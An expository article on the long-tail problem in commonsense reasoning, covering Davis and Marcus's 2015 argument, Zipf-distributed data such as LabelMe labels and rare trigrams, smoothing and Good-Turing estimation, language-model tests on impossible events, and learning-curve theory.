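# The long-tail problem in commonsense reasoning: why rare but valid cases are hard for AI systems that learn from data

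## Commonsense reasoning and the long-tail argument of 2015

Commonsense reasoning is the ability to draw everyday conclusions about objects, people and events, which almost any adult does without effort. For example, people expect a wet floor when they knock a full cup off a table, and they guess that a neighbour carrying a suitcase to a taxi is going on a trip. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give machines this ability since the 1950s, but for decades they made less progress on it than on chess or algebra, which people find much harder.

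One explanation for the slow progress is that in many domains a few kinds of case come up all the time, while a vast number of others are each so rare that no single one matters much, though together they matter a good deal. People handle the unusual cases easily, but a system that learns from data may have met few examples of each, or none. A plot of the frequencies, from the most common kind to the rarest, drops steeply and then stays close to zero for a very long way, hence the name "long tail". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist, both at New York University, applied the idea to common sense in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

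### The review and its five obstacles

Their article appeared in the September 2015 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, and made the cover, which shows a robot trying to cut off a tree limb from the wrong side. It surveys why common sense matters to AI, what researchers had achieved and what stood in their way. It opens with questions that sound silly, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether a polyester shirt would do for a salad, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin. People know the answers without looking them up, and they rely on such knowledge constantly. They use it to rule out a shirt as a substitute for lettuce, or to tell which is which when they see a six-foot figure holding a two-foot figure and hear that the two are father and son.

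Definitions of commonsense reasoning vary a little. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) quote two in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. Davis describes a body of knowledge, "what a typical seven year old knows about the world", which includes time, space, physical objects, people and society. Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque emphasize using ordinary experience to reach ordinary practical goals. The difference is real because a system could have the knowledge and still fail to use it.

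Davis and Marcus used machine translation to illustrate what happens without common sense. German has one verb for a person who is working and another for a device that is working. In June 2015 Google Translate chose correctly for "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working", because each noun often appeared near the right verb in the texts behind the system. When Davis and Marcus put a few words between the noun and the verb, this statistical substitute for common sense failed. The system used the verb for people in "The telephone on the desk is working" and the verb for devices in a sentence about an electrician who had come to fix the telephone. The example describes 2015 software, and Davis and Marcus themselves called the program a moving target.

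The review credits researchers with good theories of taxonomies (a dog is a mammal, so a dog has fur), time, actions and their effects, and the direction in which linked quantities change. They had also collected many facts. The public version of CYC, a knowledge base that a team had been writing by hand since 1984, held 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, but nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its coverage. NELL, a program that gathered facts from the web, had collected 9,047 instances of "amphibian" and none of "poem".

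Davis and Marcus name five obstacles to giving AI systems common sense, and the long tail is the fourth. The other four are that researchers understand many everyday domains poorly or have hardly studied them, that situations which look simple can have an intricate logical structure, that commonsense conclusions are usually plausible rather than certain, and that it is hard to decide how general a piece of knowledge should be. In late 2024 or early 2025, in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, Davis and Marcus judged that much of what they had raised remained unsolved in the systems of the time.

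### Head, tail and Zipf's law

In this argument, a category is a kind of case that a system must handle, such as a phrase, a type of object or a type of situation, and each occurrence of it is an instance. A camera that records nine cars and one unicycle has recorded ten instances of two categories. The few common categories form the head. The long tail consists of the very many categories that are each rare but together make up a significant share of all instances. There is no natural boundary between the head and the tail, so whoever describes the data chooses the frequency rank that separates them.

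The term "long tail" comes from business. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Chris Anderson, who described how niche products can together make up a substantial part of total sales, especially online, where a seller can stock an enormous range.

Long tails often follow Zipf's law, in which a category's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, or to a power of its rank. Suppose there are 50,000 categories and the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank. The second category then occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. Each category's share of all instances is 1/rank divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000, which is about 11.4. The category at rank r therefore makes up 1/(11.4 × r) of all instances, and the most common category makes up just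 under 9%.

| Ranks | Number of categories | Share of all instances | Frequency of the last category in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 46% | 1 in 1,140 |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 20% | 1 in 11,400 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 20% | 1 in 114,000 |
| 10,001–50,000 | 40,000 | 14% | 1 in 570,000 |

The top 100 categories supply about 46% of the instances, so a system that handled only those would look promising. It would have to handle 900 more categories to cover the next 20% or so of the instances, and another 9,000 to cover the 20% after that. The rarest 40,000 categories supply about 14% of the instances, although each occurs less than once in 100,000 instances.

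Whether a domain has a long tail depends on the share of instances that its rare categories supply together, not on the number of those categories. That share depends on how steeply the frequencies fall. If frequency were proportional to 1/rank squared, the top 100 categories would supply more than 99% of instances and the rarest 40,000 only about one in 20,000, so a designer could ignore those 40,000 and few users would notice.

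### Labelled images

Davis and Marcus point to long tails in two kinds of data. One is running text, where a great many three-word phrases are easy to understand but almost never written. The other is collections of labelled images, for which they cite Russell, Torralba and colleagues (2007) on *LabelMe*, an online tool. Its users trace the outline of any object in a photograph and type whatever name seems right, with no fixed list to choose from.

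By 21 December 2006 the database held 111,490 outlines under 4,210 different descriptions. "Person walking" was the most common, with 25,330 outlines, followed by car (6,548), head (5,599), tree (4,909) and window (3,823). Russell and colleagues list 21 of the most common descriptions, down to desk (656). Those 21 make up 0.5% of the descriptions but 59% of the outlines. The remaining 4,189 descriptions average about 11 outlines each.

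Under Zipf's law, frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so multiplying each count by its rank should always give the same number. From second place to twenty-first on the published list, the product stays between roughly 12,000 and 20,000, which is a close fit for data that volunteers typed in freely. The product for "person walking" is well above that range, possibly because the database counts the frames of a video as separate pictures, so one pedestrian walking past a camera can add many outlines.

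Some of the tail comes from wording. Russell and colleagues warn that "car", "car occluded" and "car side" all describe one category, and "tree" and "trees" both appear among the 21 descriptions they list. Merging such duplicates would enlarge the head and shorten the tail, but a later count suggests that a long tail would remain. In a 2010 paper also titled *LabelMe*, Torralba, Russell and Yuen examined the collection after it had grown to more than 400,000 annotations. They found a few dozen object classes with thousands of examples and thousands of classes with a handful, again in line with Zipf's law, and they cite other image databases with the same distribution. The number of different descriptions was still growing, with no sign of levelling off. By then window ranked first with 25,741 instances, ahead of car with 20,304. Which classes are in the head evidently depends in part on where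 people point their cameras and what they choose to outline.

Torralba and colleagues also observe that the builders of benchmarks, or standard test sets, commonly supply similar numbers of training examples for every class. This simplifies comparisons but removes the long-tail problem, because no class has far fewer examples than the others. A good score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the same method would work when some objects are much rarer than others, as they are in the world.

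### Outliers, invalid input and data of another kind

A rare but valid case is one that seldom or never occurs in the data, yet is well formed, possible and easy for people to understand. Writers on machine learning often don't distinguish such cases from other things that look odd in a dataset.

Li and colleagues contrast a photograph of a lobster that is hard to make out against a cluttered background with one of a crab mislabelled "lobster". Both are hard for a learning system. The lobster photograph is a valid example, and the system should learn to recognise more like it, whereas the crab's label is an error that someone should correct or keep the system from learning. Li and colleagues complain that researchers confuse the two in practice, applying to corrupted data the remedies meant for unusual examples and filtering out valid but rare examples as outliers, so that overzealous cleaning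 can remove the tail of the data.

A learning system is in a worse position than a person who inspects the pictures. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n typically contributes one example, which is worth learning because more of the same kind will turn up later. Feldman calls such subpopulations "atypical". Others, the "outliers", are so much rarer that learning their one example brings next to no benefit. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation it comes from, so it must memorise the outliers as well to benefit from the atypical ones. Feldman uses "outlier" only for extreme rarity, whereas many people who clean data use it for anything suspicious, including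 mistakes.

Some rare input is invalid, such as a sentence with its words shuffled or a corrupted file, and contains nothing for a person to understand. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a borderline case. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016), an early reply to the 2015 review, calls it probably the most famous example of the long tail. The sentence shows that a grammatical sentence can be extremely rare. But it describes no possible state of affairs, so a machine that can't interpret it has not failed at common sense.

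The long-tail problem is also distinct from a change in the source of the data. If a system trained on street photographs is given a hospital's X-rays, it fails because the source has changed. X-rays are common in hospitals. A long tail causes trouble even when the source stays the same, because any sample of reasonable size contains few examples of the rare categories. Current usage blurs this distinction. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys work on the large systems that learn to produce text from web-scale collections, and reports that the literature has no single agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. Its own definition is broad, covering rare diseases, local statutes, languages with little presence online, and events that took place after a model's training ended. An election that fills every newspaper is not rare in any ordinary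 sense. A model with no record of it needs newer data, but newer data would not help with an unusual situation that no newspaper will ever report.

### The argument in six steps

Davis and Marcus spread their reasoning over a few paragraphs of the review. Set out in order, it runs as follows.

1. In many domains a few categories supply most instances, and very many categories supply the rest.
2. The rare categories together make up a significant fraction of all instances.
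3. A system that learns from data handles a category only after it has had enough examples of it.
4. So progress is quick up to a mediocre level and then slows.
5. Commonsense knowledge is distributed in this way.
6. So a little commonsense knowledge pays little.

Anyone with a large enough dataset can check steps 1 and 2 by counting, and the counts for the LabelMe images support both steps. But the steps are claims about "many domains", so each new domain requires a separate count.

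Step 3, the need for examples, is a reconstruction. Davis and Marcus do not state it, but their argument needs some premise linking rarity to difficulty. They write that high quality is hard to attain because a significant fraction of problems fall into very infrequent categories. This explains the difficulty only if a category's rarity makes it hard for the system, and rarity often doesn't make a category hard for people.

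Feldman explicitly states a premise of this sort, that a learning algorithm may be unable to predict accurately on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one member. Feldman also calculates how much the tail then affects accuracy, using the distribution in the table above, with 50,000 categories and frequency proportional to 1/rank. If the learner receives 50,000 examples, about 17% of them will be the only example of their category. A learner that does not fit those single examples ends up about 7% short of the best accuracy it could have reached. The basic model behind these numbers makes strong assumptions. It does not represent similarity between categories, and for a significant part of them the learner cannot work out the right answer without having seen it.

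There is some evidence that real systems behave similarly. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later searched standard image collections for pairs of pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training picture would markedly lower accuracy on its test partner without affecting other test pictures. They found many such pairs, typically two unusual pictures that resemble each other. Step 3 therefore holds for at least part of the tail for image classifiers of that period. However, classifying a picture is recognition, while much of common sense involves working something out from what one already knows.

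The 2016 reply, *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence*, argues that most generalisations that go beyond a body of data will be rare in that data or missing from it, and that there may be no need to worry about the tail at all. Its example is the rule that if A comes before B, and B before C, then A comes before C. Someone who knows that rule can put three events in order even if no text has ever mentioned them together. Davis and Marcus partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that an intelligent robot would presumably infer many specific facts when needed, without having stored them. They add that somebody must still describe the knowledge that supports the inference and build the engine that carries it out.

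Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a category. If "a sharp object enters a softer one" is a single category, a system's training data will contain a great many examples of it, but if every pairing of tool and material is its own category, most categories will have no examples at all. The data do not determine which choice is right. This is the last of the five obstacles, deciding how general a piece of knowledge should be. Step 3 cannot be tested on a system until someone has made that decision for it.

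Given the first three steps, the slowdown in step 4 follows from arithmetic like that in the table. Davis and Marcus consider this pattern familiar in AI, where early work soon produces mediocre results and further gains then come ever more slowly. They also say that partial success may be acceptable, or extremely valuable, in a given application.

They present step 5 as a conjecture: "We conjecture that long-tail phenomena are pervasive in commonsense reasoning". They mean both frequency in texts, which is how often the sources a system learns from state a fact, and frequency of need, which is how often a task calls for it. The two could differ, since a fact may be useful every day but too obvious for anyone to write down. The review supports the conjecture with one example, a robot waiter that must not serve a drink in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, and does not measure either frequency.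 Its evidence for long tails in other areas comes from phrases and object labels rather than commonsense facts.

Eight years later, Delgrande and colleagues treated the conjecture as fact. Writing on behalf of researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that writes knowledge down in explicit symbolic form, they list the long tail among the main challenges of commonsense reasoning and assert without qualification that commonsense domains are subject to it. They give reasons but no counts. General rules cover a large proportion of cases but leave a large, arguably unbounded, number of exceptions. For example, birds fly, but penguins do not. Rules about actions have exceptions too. Turning the key starts the car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or someone has stuffed a rag into the exhaust, and nobody can complete the list. They credit Brachman and Levesque with the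 observation that such exceptions, though each is very rare, are numerous enough that one or another is reasonably likely to occur. For instance, if 1,000 independent mishaps each have one chance in 1,000 of spoiling a plan, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will spoil it. This argument makes the conjecture plausible for exceptions to rules, but it does not show how often everyday tasks run into them.

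Step 6, that a little commonsense knowledge helps little, requires an assumption beyond the frequencies, for instance that a task needs many facts at once and fails if any one of them is missing. Without such an assumption, a little knowledge could help a lot. If the need for facts followed the frequencies in the table, the hundred most needed facts would meet nearly half of all needs.

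## Rare phrases that anyone understands

Counting phrases can test the first two steps of the argument on language. Davis and Marcus use the trigram, a sequence of three consecutive words, as their category. "Of the year" is common. "Moldy blueberry soda" and "gymnasts writing novels" are so rare that Google found no page with either on 9 June 2015, yet English speakers understand both immediately.

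Such phrases turn up in ordinary writing too. One book review contained at least eight trigrams that Google found nowhere else, not counting any with a proper noun. A year earlier, in the newspaper article *Eight (No, Nine!) Problems With Big Data*, Marcus and Davis (2014) had counted nine new trigrams, including "dumbed-down escapist fare", in a review by the actor Rob Lowe, probably the same one. They concluded that no body of data will ever include all the trigrams people might use, because people keep inventing new ones.

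Search engine counts are rough evidence. Deniz Yuret (2006), in *using google as language model*, got 497 hits for "most cherished memory is" but only 223 for "cherished memory is", although every page with the longer phrase also contains the shorter one. No one can repeat the 2015 search now, because the article and the works that quote it have put both phrases online. The training data of a recent language model very likely contain "moldy blueberry soda", mostly in texts that cite it as an example of a phrase people don't write.

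### How much of a new text is missing from a large corpus

Almost all possible trigrams are gibberish like "the of soda", so the number missing from a text is a poor measure of the tail of rare but valid phrases. In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman (1996) used a vocabulary of 65,173 words and about 250 million words of news text. That vocabulary allows about 277 trillion trigrams, and the text can contain fewer than one in a million of them.

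A better measure is n-gram coverage, the percentage of n-word sequences (n-grams) in a new document that also occur in the training corpus, the text a system learns from. *Another Look at the Data Sparsity Problem* (Allison, Guthrie and Guthrie, 2006) measured coverage for several kinds of document and found that even very large corpora leave out large portions of the language. More data always increased coverage, but the size of the increase depended on where the extra text and the test documents came from.

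*A Closer Look at Skip-gram Modelling* (Guthrie, Allison and colleagues, 2006) calls language "a system of rare events" and tries to cover more phrases with the same corpus by letting the n-grams skip words. If the corpus contains "moldy old blueberry soda" but not "moldy blueberry soda", skipping "old" lets it cover the second phrase too.

Even with a vocabulary limited to 20,000 words, 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* contained only 58.6% of the trigrams (three-word sequences) in a test text. Lillian Lee (1997) reports this figure, which came from the speech researcher Doug Paul, in *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*.

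Corpora have since grown more than ten-thousandfold. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed nearly all of the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama family of language models. Tokens are the pieces a model's software splits text into, and they are often shorter than words ("Manifesto" is split into three). The researchers then looked up every short token sequence from three standard question sets. The table shows the percentage that never occur in the corpus.

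| Length of sequence | TriviaQA (trivia questions) | NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) | CoQA (questions about a given passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 3 tokens | 3.3% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 4 tokens | 15.0% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
| 5 tokens | 32.0% | 44.4% | 24.8% |

Some of the sequences missing from the corpus are meaningless fragments, such as the end of one word followed by a stray quotation mark. Others are ordinary English phrases, such as "Rex ran home" and "man on that houseboat".

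These figures are not strictly comparable with the 41%, since questions are not newspaper articles and three tokens are usually less than three words. Still, the size of the drop suggests that much of the trigram tail of the 1990s was due to small corpora. But at five tokens, a quarter to nearly half of the sequences are new even to this corpus. Kyunghyun Cho (2015) notes in *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* that for a corpus of fixed size, the gaps get worse as sentences get longer.

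So steps 1 and 2 hold for phrases, but the size of the tail depends on the phrase length chosen as the category and the amount of text collected.

### Estimating what a sample lacks

Zhang and colleagues could measure the gaps because they had both a corpus and a set of new questions to look up in it. It is also possible to estimate the gaps from the sample alone. The quantity to estimate is the missing mass, the probability that the next instance belongs to a category not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to do this during the Second World War, while they were breaking codes at Bletchley Park. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, explain the method for linguists. Its central formula is very short:

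missing mass ≈ (number of categories seen exactly once) / (number of all instances)

The estimate works because we can treat the next instance from the same source almost like one picked at random from the sample. The picked instance would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others if its category occurs just once in the sample. The probability of picking such an instance is the number of categories seen once divided by the number of instances, so this fraction also estimates the chance that the next instance will be new.

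The camera recorded nine cars and one unicycle. Only the unicycle's category was seen exactly once in the ten instances, so the estimated chance that the next vehicle will be of a new kind is 1/10, or 10%, though ten instances are too few for much confidence. Gale and Sampson use a much larger sample of 30,902 instances, which records the patterns of consonants and weak vowels between two full vowels in recorded English speech. The most common pattern, a single consonant, occurs 7,846 times, and 120 patterns occur just once. The missing mass is therefore about 120/30,902, or 0.0039, so about 39 of the next 10,000 instances should show a pattern that the sample lacks.

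A missing mass of 0.4% is small enough to ignore for many purposes. But in Feldman's calculation, 17% of examples were the only one of their category, which implies that about one in six further examples would belong to a category the learner had never seen.

The formula gives only a total for the unseen categories, without identifying or counting them. It also assumes that instances are independent draws from one source, which is not true of words. A phrase that occurs three times in one article and nowhere else does not count as seen once, though it is no more likely to appear in the next article than many phrases that occur only once. The estimate therefore tends to be too low for new articles. Gale and Sampson accept that the assumption is usually false but think the resulting error is often negligible in a large sample.

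### What a system can do with a count of zero

Step 3 of the argument, the need for examples, would be a serious obstacle if a system could do nothing with a phrase it had never seen, as was true of the simplest statistical systems. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, and early ones did so by counting. In an example from Chen and Goodman, the model estimates the probability that "the" follows "burnish" by dividing the number of times "burnish the" occurs in the training text by the number of times "burnish" occurs. If "burnish the" never occurs, the estimate is zero, and a speech recogniser that relies on it will reject the phrase no matter how clearly someone says it. The model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, so one such pair gives the whole sentence a probability of zero.

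Techniques for correcting such estimates are called smoothing. The crudest adds one to the count of every pair. Suppose "burnish" occurred four times, each time before a different word, and the vocabulary has 65,173 words. Each of those four words now gets a probability of 2/65,177, and every other word gets 1/65,177. This removes the zeros, but the estimates are absurd, since the four words that actually followed "burnish" now have a combined probability of about 1 in 8,000. Gale and Sampson report that this method's estimates can be wrong by a factor of several thousand.

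Adding one has another flaw. It gives "burnish the" and "burnish thou" the same probability if neither occurred, although "the" is far more common than "thou". The remedy is to mix the estimate for the pair with an estimate for the single word:

P(the | burnish) = λ × (share of "burnish" followed by "the") + (1 − λ) × (share of "the" among all words)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is one half, "the" makes up 5% of all words, and "thou" makes up one in a million. The first term is zero for both pairs, so "burnish the" gets 2.5% and "burnish thou" gets one in two million. Chen and Goodman compared smoothing methods on corpora of different sizes. Adding a constant performed poorly, and some methods that combine longer sequences with shorter ones in this way did consistently well.

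Marcus and Davis are right that no corpus will contain every trigram, but by the 1990s a well-built system could estimate the probability of many of the missing ones from their parts.

The estimate may still be bad. If the training text contains neither "moldy blueberry soda" nor "blueberry soda", the model falls back on the frequency of "soda" alone. It will then assign a higher probability to "moldy blueberry sofa" if "sofa" appears more often than "soda" in the text. People avoid this mistake because they know that soda, like juice and jam, can taste of blueberries.

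Lee's thesis fills this kind of gap with statistics from similar words. In an invented example, "stale" never comes before "soda" in the corpus, and the two words used most like it are "old" and "flat". If "old" precedes "soda" once in 1,000 uses and "flat" once in 50, and the program gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for their similarity to "stale", the estimate is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 1 in 200. On word pairs, Lee found that a method of this type beat standard smoothing by a statistically significant but modest margin, because few of the test pairs were unseen. Lee expected larger gains on trigrams (three-word sequences), where unseen cases are much more common.

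Neural language models apply the same idea throughout by using word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a program adjusts during training until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar lists. The model computes its predictions from these lists, and similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. What it learns about "moldy strawberry jam" therefore affects what it predicts for "moldy blueberry soda", and nobody has to write down which words are alike. This is one reason a neural model handles phrases missing from its training data better than a table of counts does.

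To test how much unfamiliar wording still matters, Zhang and colleagues gave the three sets of questions to two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured how well the frequency of a question's token sequences predicted whether the model would answer correctly, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The prediction scored about 0.6 for the larger model on questions it had to answer from memory, but there was no measurable relation for questions about a supplied passage. Even the 0.6 may partly reflect subject matter, since questions in unusual words are often about obscure topics.

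### Chomsky's sentence and Pereira's calculation

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as a jumble. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, and argued that any statistical model would therefore rule out both on the same grounds. If so, knowledge of grammar could not come from statistics of this sort.

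The argument works for a table of word-pair counts, since every pair in both strings gets a zero. Adding the frequencies of single words barely helps, because the two strings contain the same five words. But Chomsky's conclusion was about any statistical model, and in 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira gave a counterexample in *Formal Grammar and Information Theory*.

Pereira's model also predicts each word from the one before it, but it goes through 16 hidden classes. The current word makes some classes more likely than others, and each class makes some next words more likely than others:

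P(next word | current word) = sum over the 16 classes of P(class | current word) × P(next word | class)

The training procedure finds the 16 classes that best fit a body of newspaper text, without being given them in advance, and words that occur in similar positions end up with similar class probabilities. The model can then treat "green" as a plausible word after "colorless" even if the two never appear together in the text, because other adjectives appear in a row there.

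Pereira found that the model assigned Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. Each string has only four word-to-word steps, so a ratio of about 21 at each step is enough to produce that overall ratio.

The calculation refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat two unseen strings alike, but probability and grammaticality are still different things. A long grammatical sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short jumble of common ones, so no single probability cut-off would separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The calculation also has little to do with understanding. The model gives one string a higher probability because its parts of speech come in a familiar order, even though the string describes nothing possible.

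### Improbable and impossible events

A system with common sense must distinguish rare events from impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from earlier research in which a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. Clothes would be the obvious choice. Leaves would be odd but would work, and water wouldn't work. People rate leaves as much more sensible than water, though probably few of them have read about anyone sleeping on a sweater full of leaves.

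Michaelov and colleagues tested whether language models give a higher probability to an unusual event than to an impossible one. Their English sentences come from a study of human readers, and each has five versions. In one set, the cure for a disease was discovered by the doctor, the patient, the guest, the medication or the stamp. The doctor is typical, the patient and the guest are unusual but possible, and the medication and the stamp are impossible. The words also differ in whether they relate to the topic, since "patient" and "medication" are associated with disease but "guest" and "stamp" are not. Each pair had one possible and one impossible sentence, and a model was right if it gave the possible one the higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. Each English comparison used 154 pairs.

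The results cover 40 openly available models:

| Possible sentence | Impossible sentence | Pairs right, from the worst model to the best |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 95.5–100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% |

The models did well when the possible event was typical. In the last row, every model did worse than guessing, usually assigning a higher probability to a medication discovering the cure than to a guest discovering it. In Mandarin, with 57 pairs per comparison and 25 models, accuracy on the same comparison ranged from 22% to 50%.

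Larger models were no better at this. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked ten models from one family, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training. Performance on the other comparisons generally improved. On the hardest one, the largest model's score fell from 46% before training to 29% at the end, though the same model reached 100% on the comparison of doctor with stamp. Training apparently strengthened the association between a topic and its words more than it strengthened any preference for possible events.

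The frequency of the key words also affected the results, and may explain part of the difference between "guest" and "medication". The sentences tested only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living one can do. Some of the impossible sentences might also seem to have a harmless reading, as when a car "was given a parking ticket by the brake", if "by" means "beside". However, the original English sentences were designed to exclude such readings, and human readers did rate the impossible versions as much less plausible.

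The experiment shows that the probability a model gives to a sentence is a poor guide to whether the event it describes could happen, which matters for any application that ranks sentences by probability. It does not show that a model would answer yes if asked whether a medication can make a discovery. Michaelov and colleagues wanted to study prediction, so they tested only base models, which have learned to continue text and have had no further training to answer questions. A model that reasons before it answers can process information about what a medication is, so its answer need not match the probability of the original sentence. The largest model in the study had about 14 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest systems of 2026.

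### The electrician and the telephone

In the 2015 translation example, Google Translate also relied on which words often appear together. It chose the right German verbs in two short sentences but the wrong ones when other words separated the noun from the verb. At the time, it was a phrase-based system that built translations from stored translations of short phrases and used n-gram statistics to choose among the candidates. In "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working", the noun just before the verb is "telephone", and the system translated "is working" as *funktioniert*, the verb for devices. In "The telephone on the desk is working", the noun just before the verb is "desk", and the system used *arbeitet*, the verb for people, possibly because people often work at desks.

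The example is a weak illustration of the long tail. Electricians, telephones and desks are all common, and the longer sentences need the same association that the system had already used in the short ones. The system lacked a way to tell which noun the verb belonged to. The German had other errors too. It used a feminine pronoun for the electrician, a masculine noun, and the clause about fixing the telephone was ungrammatical. Davis and Marcus add that the same query could produce different translations within minutes, and that a trivial change of wording could change the choice of verb, so a single output is limited evidence of what the system could do.

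Google began to replace this technology with neural networks in 2016. Most translation systems now use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and so do the large language models that many people use for translation. A transformer computes a vector for each word from the other words in the sentence and learns how much weight to give each of them, whether they are adjacent or twenty words apart. It can therefore connect "telephone" with "working" even when "on the desk" comes between them, so both of the longer sentences should be easy for it.

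A sentence like "The robot in the kitchen is working" is harder, because either German verb is possible. If the robot is doing the dishes, a translator would write *arbeitet*, but if a technician has just replaced its battery, *funktioniert* is the better choice. The system has to infer which meaning is intended from the rest of the text or the situation.

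## Why progress slows after a fast start

Step 4 of the argument is that progress is quick up to a mediocre level and then slow. This describes the shape of a learning curve, which plots a system's error against the amount of its training data. The table of 50,000 categories makes this plausible because the 100 most common categories supply nearly half of all instances. A short formula makes it exact. The slowdown can be mild or so severe that more data hardly helps, depending on how steeply frequencies fall from common categories to rare ones.

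### A learner that only remembers

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies what is plausibly the simplest learner that shows this slowdown. The learner stores every example with its correct answer. When a new instance belongs to a category it has stored, it repeats the stored answer. Otherwise, it fails. Hutter assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source and that all instances of a category have the same answer.

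Let f_k be the frequency of category k. After P examples, the learner gets the next instance wrong because of category k if none of the P examples belonged to k, which has probability (1 − f_k)^P, and the next instance does, which has probability f_k. Adding up over all categories gives the expected error:

expected error after P examples = sum over k of f_k × (1 − f_k)^P

The missing mass is the total probability of all the cases that don't appear in a sample. Good and Turing's method estimates it from a single sample. Hutter's formula uses the true frequencies to calculate the expected missing mass for a sample of any size.

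If there are K equally common categories, the formula reduces to (1 − 1/K)^P, or roughly e^(−P/K). With 1,000 categories, the first 1,000 examples reduce the error to 37%, and every further 1,000 examples remove 63% of the remaining error. After 10,000 examples, the learner fails about once in 22,000 instances.

Now suppose that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, with f_k proportional to k^−(1+a). A large a means that the frequencies fall steeply and the tail is thin. After P examples, the learner has almost certainly met the categories that are much more common than 1 in P and has missed most of those that are much rarer. The boundary is at the rank where f_k is about 1/P, and that rank grows in proportion to P^(1/(1+a)). The categories beyond any rank r have a combined share proportional to r^−a. Putting the boundary rank in place of r gives the learning curve:

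expected error is proportional to P^(−a/(1+a))

Halving the error therefore takes 2^((1+a)/a) times as much data. For a = 1, this is 2², or 4 times as much. For a = 0.1, it is 2¹¹, or about 2,000 times as much. Halving the error again multiplies the data by another 2,000, to about four million times the original amount.

The table shows the expected error for four distributions. The columns for a = 1 and a = 0.1 have infinitely many categories and use the constants Hutter calculated. The last column is the distribution from the earlier table, with 50,000 categories and frequency proportional to 1/rank.

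| Examples | 1,000 equally common categories | a = 1 | a = 0.1 | 50,000 categories, 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 8.9% | 77% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.8% | 63% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.9% | 51% | 31% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.3% | 41% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.09% | 34% | 0.6% |

With a = 1, the first 100 examples reduce error by 91 percentage points, the next 900 by six, and the next 9,000 by two. This matches the fast start and slow finish that Davis and Marcus describe, though 9% error after 100 examples is better than mediocre. With a = 0.1, the learner still fails on half of all instances after 10,000 examples and on a third after a million. When all categories are equally common, the learner starts slowly and finishes quickly.

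The last column also ends quickly. Its rarest category occurs about once in 570,000 instances, so a million examples include most of the list. Hutter saw this effect begin with real words. In the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of the different words occurred only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, but with more data the true error fell faster than the fit because the list of words was finite. The slowdown lasts only as long as new categories keep turning up. LabelMe users were still adding new descriptions when Torralba and colleagues counted them, and people will never run out of new phrases. Nobody has counted everyday situations this way.

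Davis and Marcus were writing about the progress of research over time, whereas Hutter's formula relates error to the amount of data. Under the formula, the ten-thousandfold growth of text corpora since the 1990s would cut the error to a hundredth of its former value if a = 1, but only to 43% if a = 0.1. A field can make steady progress even when error falls very slowly with added data, provided the data grow fast enough.

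### Uneven faults and deliberate searches

The formula predates its use in AI. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, proves the results for equal and for Zipf-distributed categories, and notes that earlier research on debugging, assembly and repair work had found the same exponent. In repair work, for example, a mechanic sees worn brake pads every week and some other faults once in a career. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mostly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on how the learner works.

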